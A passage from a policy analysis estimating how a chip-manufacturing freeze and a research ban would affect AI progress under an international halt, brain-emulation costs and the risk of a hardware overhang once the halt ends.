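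Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. That stage can make a large difference to capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. In 2026, however, loss suddenly fell faster while two indices of capability stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*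 (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer answer.

| What gets cheaper | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model to a given loss | 2012–2023 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Training a language model to a given loss | 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| Training a frontier model to a given benchmark score | to 2025 | about 9 (3 to 40) |
| Using a model that reaches a given benchmark score | to 2026 | about 13 |

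### A billion-dollar run after thirty years

Suppose training a certain AI costs $1 billion today. The next table shows what the same capability would cost later if hardware prices halved every 2.5 years, if algorithms improved 1.3-fold or threefold a year, or if both happened.

| What improves | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | $62.5 million | $3.9 million | $244,000 |
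| Algorithms only, 1.3-fold a year | $72.5 million | $5.3 million | $382,000 |
| Algorithms only, threefold a year | $17,000 | 29 cents | $0.000005 |
| Hardware, and algorithms at 1.3-fold | $4.5 million | $21,000 | $93 |
| Hardware, and algorithms at threefold | $1,060 | 0.1 cents | $0.000000001 |

Hardware progress alone makes the training run 4,096 times cheaper in thirty years. The two algorithms-only rows show a perfect freeze, in which the price of compute never falls. Even at the slower rate of algorithmic progress, a capability that only the largest companies can buy today would cost about as much as a house.

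The 30-year results for the threefold rate are absurd. At the 2026 price of $519,000 for 10^24 FLOP, $1 billion buys about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP. Thirty years of threefold annual progress would reduce the compute needed for the same result to 9.4 × 10^12 FLOP, which an H100 can perform in about a hundredth of a second. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with a billion parameters could be trained on only about 1,200 words, or three pages of text, which is too little to teach it mathematics, programming and biology by any method.

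There must therefore be a floor, though nobody knows where it is. The fast rates also come from short periods when money and computing power were growing quickly, and according to Gundlach and colleagues, they depend heavily on one invention that may have no equal. Developers also choose which benchmarks to work on, so scores on the tests researchers track may improve faster than abilities nobody measures.

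But the rate wouldn't have to last thirty years to undermine a halt, because seven years of threefold annual gains would make the run about 2,200 times cheaper. Progress could also speed up before it slows down. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly because AI systems will help find them.

### Does better software need more hardware?

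All these rates come from a period when AI companies' computing power grew every year. If the extra hardware drove part of the progress in software, then limiting hardware would slow software progress too.

Companies use a lot of computation for experiments. Researchers can't tell by argument which of their ideas will work, so they test them on smaller models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a formula taken from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

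software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same staff, ten times the research compute would make progress 2.8 times as fast, and a tenth of the compute would slow progress to 35% of its former rate. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of experiments is a reason for rules that restrict research compute. But under this formula, if research compute stopped growing and the staff stayed the same, progress would continue at its old speed.

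The AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, gives hardware a larger role. In a 2026 online discussion, one of its developers estimated that if computing power for both experiments and training stopped growing at the start of 2027, AI would take over an AI company's coding work in 2039, instead of 2030 as in the model's default forecast. Superintelligence would follow more than five years later, instead of 1.33 years later.

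One factor of two in the fourfold delay comes from slower software progress, and the other from the final training runs, which would no longer get bigger. In the model, ten times as much experimental compute raises research effort 2.5-fold, close to Tadepalli's figure, whereas 100 times as much coding labour only about doubles it. Compute for experiments has been growing about threefold a year, so it accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. If it stopped growing, software progress would gradually slow, averaging about half its normal speed over the first twelve years.

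The length of the delay depends heavily on when growth stops. If it stopped at the start of 2029, automated coding would arrive in March 2031, about a year later than in the default forecast, because companies would already have most of the computing power they needed when growth stopped. It is too late, at the end of 2026, to negotiate a worldwide stop for January, so the smaller delay is more realistic.

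Neither result applies directly to a node freeze. The model held the *quantity* of compute constant, but under a node freeze companies could buy as many permitted chips as they could pay for. Even if fabs also kept their output flat, the world's stock would grow about sixfold in ten years. In the model, six times the compute would double research effort. To get the longer delays, governments would need a much stricter output cap or direct limits on researchers' compute.

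The NanoGPT speedrun also suggests that methods can improve quickly on fixed hardware. In this public contest, which began in May 2024, participants train a 124-million-parameter language model to a set loss as fast as they can on eight H100s. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) examines the results. By March 2026, participants had cut the training time 31-fold, or about 6.5-fold a year. Eight H100s are half of what the MIRI draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

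That rate is well above Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small models, but the two aren't directly comparable because the contest measures time, so participants also gain by keeping the chips busier. They could start by adding techniques that others had already published, sometimes after far larger experiments. METR also warns that only successful attempts appear in the record, and that training such a small model may differ substantially from training at the frontier. The contest shows that engineers can make a known task much cheaper without new hardware, but it is weaker evidence that they could discover a new capability that way.

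Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute may explain more of the measured progress than a steady flow of new ideas does, and perhaps most of it. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage grew with it. If training runs stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the logic but thinks the effect is small over short periods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the company records a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the bigger run, it should test the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP. The old methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that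 result, which would make the true gain 2.5-fold. Davidson expects the real correction to be minor because he thinks companies compare methods every few months, before their runs have grown much. Only the companies have the data to check this, and he asks them to publish it.

His argument is about a rapid burst of AI improving its own software. A halt lasting decades is closer to the case that Gundlach and colleagues describe, because it would keep permitted runs small throughout. Progress of 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year therefore seems a better guess for a long halt than threefold, unless the dangerous methods already exist when the halt begins. In that case, engineers would only have to make them cheaper, and the speedrun suggests they could do that fast.

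### Why a halt would have to restrict research

Scher and colleagues cover research in their draft agreement because better algorithms would undermine a limit on FLOP. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, and does not restrict smaller ones. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the capability that takes 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP to train today could be reached without exceeding the ban's threshold in about seven years, and without needing approval in about eleven. If it improves 1.3-fold a year, reaching those points would take about 29 and 46 years. Even a perfect freeze on the price of compute would not delay any of these dates.

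Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but they would then have to find smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to become intractable, even though inspectors could still monitor declared facilities and track new chips.

Limiting one route to better AI can also push developers towards another. Lorica describes Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, capability at a constant pretraining loss still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of those models. He doubts the result would carry over neatly to the leading companies under a real cap. Still, a node freeze would create a similar incentive, because companies that could no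 longer buy better chips would have more reason to spend money on algorithms.

The MIRI draft would therefore prohibit some machine learning research and use interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. Research is harder to police than chip production because a researcher can work out an idea on paper, test it on a few legal chips and publish it anonymously. The ban would probably slow algorithmic progress but not stop it.

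How much a freeze adds depends on how well the research ban works. The table shows how long it would take for the $1 billion run to cost $1 million. The middle column assumes that a freeze stops between a quarter and three-fifths of the fall in the price of compute, as past trends suggest.

| Algorithmic progress | No freeze | Realistic freeze | Price of compute held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 years | 33 to 62 years | never |
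| 1.3-fold a year | 13 years | 15 to 19 years | 26 years |
| Threefold a year | 5.0 years | 5.3 to 5.7 years | 6.3 years |

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a realistic freeze would gain three to eight months, which could hardly justify its cost to other industries. If governments stopped algorithmic progress completely, the freeze would gain 8 to 37 years. A research ban that stopped most of the work might leave progress at about 1.3-fold a year, and a freeze would then gain two to six years.

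## Would a freeze delay brain emulation too, and what happens when it ends?

Some advocates of a long halt want it to last until scientists can emulate human brains. They hope a computer copy of a trustworthy person would start out with human values, and could do the most dangerous AI research or make AI built from scratch unnecessary. But an emulation needs a lot of computing power, which a freeze is meant to keep expensive.

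### Two routes to a digital mind

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern argues that brain emulation depends mainly on powerful hardware, because it copies a brain without anyone having to understand it. AI built from scratch depends more on good algorithms, and researchers may find methods that need far less computation than a brain does. Slower hardware progress therefore makes emulation less likely to come first, while slower software progress makes it more likely. Slowing both might leave the odds unchanged and only postpone the result.

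Gwern notes that many people consider emulations untrustworthy and dangerous. For them, the delay is a reason to slow Moore's law, but anyone relying on emulation to end a halt has a reason not to slow it.

But these odds assume that both kinds of research are legal. Under a halt, AI built from scratch can come first only if somebody cheats or the halt collapses, so emulation has to arrive before that happens. A freeze would raise costs for both cheats and emulation researchers. It would improve emulation's chances of coming first if computing power is the main obstacle for the cheats, and reduce them if it is the main obstacle for the emulation researchers.

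### How much computing does one emulation need?

Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation requires. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 roadmap whose estimates for a human brain run from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. The report also works through two reference cases. In the simpler one, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates the electrical currents in each. It also lets synapses, the connections between neurons, grow briefly stronger or weaker with use.

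Synapses account for nearly all the work in the complex case. The program updates each one every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. If the brain has 170 trillion synapses and each update takes eight operations, the total is

1.7 × 10^14 × 10^4 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second.

An H100 gets most of its advertised speed from tensor cores, which are little use for the irregular calculations in a simulated brain. Its ordinary units perform about 6.7 × 10^13 32-bit operations per second, so the emulation would need about 210,000 chips to run in real time.

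Most of those updates change nothing, because a typical neuron in the human cortex fires only a few times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, though the reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once.

Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips still have to store the state of every synapse. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a human brain made of very simple neurons would need 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of memory and about 20,000 GPUs. The more complex case fits the same range, since 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses is 2.7 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one real-time emulation needs roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents.

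That range may be too low. Estimates of the number of synapses go up to 1,000 trillion, and neither reference case includes the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. An emulated scientist who couldn't remember yesterday's experiment would be no help with alignment. Communication between chips is also a problem. In the largest simulation so far, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 GPUs, but the model was 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons attributes this mainly to the GPUs waiting for signals from one another.

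### The price of an emulation

At $30,000 each, 20,000 H100s cost $600 million, and the full range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips costs $300 million to $1.2 billion. Servers, networking, a share of the building and five years of electricity would bring the $600 million to about $1.2 billion, or $27,000 for each hour the emulation runs.

Newer chips are already cheaper for this purpose. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 5,600 of them have as much memory as 20,000 H100s. At $35,000 each, they would cost $194 million. If a freeze held prices at their 2026 level, many companies and governments could therefore still afford a single emulation.

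The world also has plenty of chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so one emulation would take a thousandth of them. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity has since grown about 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests a stock of around 50 million by the end of 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted 40 million. Epoch AI also lists a single data centre with 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, enough for 15 emulations.

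A freeze would be a more serious obstacle to anyone who wanted many emulations than to the group that built the first one. A thousand emulated researchers would need 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as the industry had sold by the end of 2025. The chips alone would cost $600 billion.

### What emulators are missing

Schons argues that computing speed isn't holding emulation back. The worm *C. elegans* is good evidence for this. It has only about 300 neurons, and a chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons. Scientists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet built a model that reproduces its full behaviour. Researchers lack the data to set such a model's parameters, such as the strength of each synapse. The best recordings capture about half the worm's neurons at once, and only while it is held still.

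The same problem is much larger for human brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scanning one within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At a resolution of 10 nm, the images would fill at least two billion terabytes. Software then has to trace each neuron through the images, and people have to correct its mistakes. In the largest piece of human brain mapped this finely, about a cubic millimetre, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces this work about 80-fold, which would still leave nearly two million working years.

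Researchers may well solve the tracing problem with better software, or by labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins. But they would still have to prepare and image the tissue. They would also have to infer neurons' behaviour from their structure, because no known method can record every neuron in a living human brain.

Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He thinks it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much. $600 million for chips is a minor expense by comparison. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not be copies of any particular person. Advocates who want to copy someone they trust would have to wait longer.

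### When would a freeze cause a delay?

If the reference case is right, a freeze would hardly delay the first emulation, because the computing power is already affordable. If emulation needs far more biological detail, the delay could be very long. The table shows when the price of the chips for one emulation would fall to $600 million, assuming it halves every two years without a freeze and every 2.8 to 5.4 years with one.

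| Computing needed | Cost of chips at H100 prices | No freeze | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | $600 million | now | now |
| 10 times as much | $6 billion | 7 years | 9 to 18 years |
| 1,000 times as much | $600 billion | 20 years | 28 to 54 years |
| A million times as much | $600 trillion | 40 years | 56 to 108 years |

In the third row, computing power would become affordable without a freeze at about the time Schons expects the rest of the work to be finished. With a freeze, researchers who had scanned a brain might have to wait decades for a machine they could afford to run it on.

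The halving times come from AI chips, and a freeze might slow emulation more than AI. Emulation gains little from tensor cores or low-precision arithmetic, so it depends more on denser memory and smaller transistors. But designers have hardly begun to build chips for event-driven simulation. Intel's Hala Point, one such system, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the synapses in a human brain would take about 1,300 Hala Point systems. Better designs could reduce that number without a new manufacturing process, as long as the halt's rules on efficient AI chips didn't forbid them.

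Most of the research leading up to emulation would be less sensitive to a freeze. A modern GPU can simulate a whole fruit fly brain, and Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with very simple neurons would take about 20. Tracing is the main exception. Google used thousands of its AI chips to trace the cubic millimetre of human brain, and a whole brain is more than a million times as large. After ten years of a freeze, a given budget would buy 2.6 to 8 times less computation for tracing than it would have without the freeze.

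The halt could hinder brain emulation more than the freeze. Even the 20 GPUs for a mouse brain could exceed the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Some researchers also fit neuron models to data with gradient descent, which developers also use to train AI, so a large fit might look like a forbidden training run. Governments would probably have to exempt emulation projects but watch them closely, because 20,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 35 hours.

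### The stored-up jump

If computing power is plentiful when researchers solve the last biological problem in brain emulation, the number of emulations could grow very quickly. A stock of 100 million H100-equivalents could run 5,000 copies of the first emulation. AI researchers worry about a similar jump when a halt on ordinary AI ends, and they call the cause a hardware overhang.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) explains the argument with an imagined five-year ban on progress in AI. Hardware keeps improving during the ban. When governments lift it, developers can immediately train much larger models than before, and AI may advance within months to where it would have been without a ban. Safety researchers would have had no chance to study the systems in between, and society no time to adjust. On this view, it might be safer to let AI advance steadily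 than to pause it.

A freeze would make the jump smaller. The table uses the earlier estimates of hardware progress to show how much more computation the same budget would buy at the end of a halt than at the start.

| Length of halt | No freeze | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.6 times | 1.9 to 3.4 times |
| 10 years | 31 times | 4 to 12 times |
| 20 years | 965 times | 14 to 139 times |

Better algorithms would add to the jump. If they improved 1.3-fold a year despite a research ban, the effective gain after ten years would be about 430-fold without a freeze and 50-fold to 160-fold with one.

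The table also leaves out chips that people bought during the halt for other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. Most of the rest belonged to other companies or did other work, and their owners could rent them to AI developers as soon as a halt ended. Only a strict output cap would keep the stock from growing to, say, 100 million during the halt, because it could reach that size even with output held at its 2025 level. A tenth of that stock could perform 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 18 times what $1 billion buys today.

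### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress, including 135 entries in a database of costs and output. An overhang would appear as a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth because something the technology depends on had improved during the pause.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry elsewhere, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years but never quite returned to the old trend, and then progress stopped again. Optical cables caught up with their trend after a pause, but that pause had an internal cause, since the next generation needed three technical changes at once. Industry in general became more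 productive while the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, yet Americans drank less after the ban than before it. A follow-up comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers the growth of the US Navy between the world wars as another possible case, but finds nothing similar in the navies of the other great powers.

AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For instance, biologists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the pause the next year. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people. The money might come back quickly, but the people would take longer. Finally, banning a technology reduces demand for its inputs, so a halt to AI would slow the development of AI chips.

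These are good reasons to doubt that a jump is inevitable, but the search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest. Few of the technologies were paused from outside, and fewer still depended on something that kept improving rapidly. A reader of AI Impacts objected that AI may be different because its bottleneck could be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record supports that objection, since its jump came once racers could get a much better engine. Lower demand for AI chips would also do less to prevent a jump than it seems, because phone makers would still pay for new processes unless a freeze stopped them.

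### Lifting the freeze

A freeze could create its own overhang in manufacturing. If the freeze banned only products, TSMC could keep developing new processes in the laboratory. After ten years at the recent pace, the best new process might be 4.4 times as dense as the best legal one, and TSMC would only have to re-equip its fabs to use it.

A ban on research would leave much less progress to release when the freeze ended. Engineers would start again from 2 nm, many of the people who knew how to develop a process would have retired, and progress might be slower than before. The hard-drive industry never made up the two years it lost to the Thai floods. But more capable AI could speed up a restart if governments ended the halt on AI at the same time.

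Governments could avoid that by lifting the halt first and keeping the freeze for some years after. They could also raise the limit on training in steps. If they started at 10^24 FLOP and tripled the limit every year, developers would not reach 3.5 × 10^28 for nine and a half years. But such a schedule assumes governments choose when to end the halt and can still control the chips. If the halt collapsed because a major country left it, developers could use all their chips at once. The size of the jump would then depend on the number and quality of the chips, and a node freeze would have limited only the quality.
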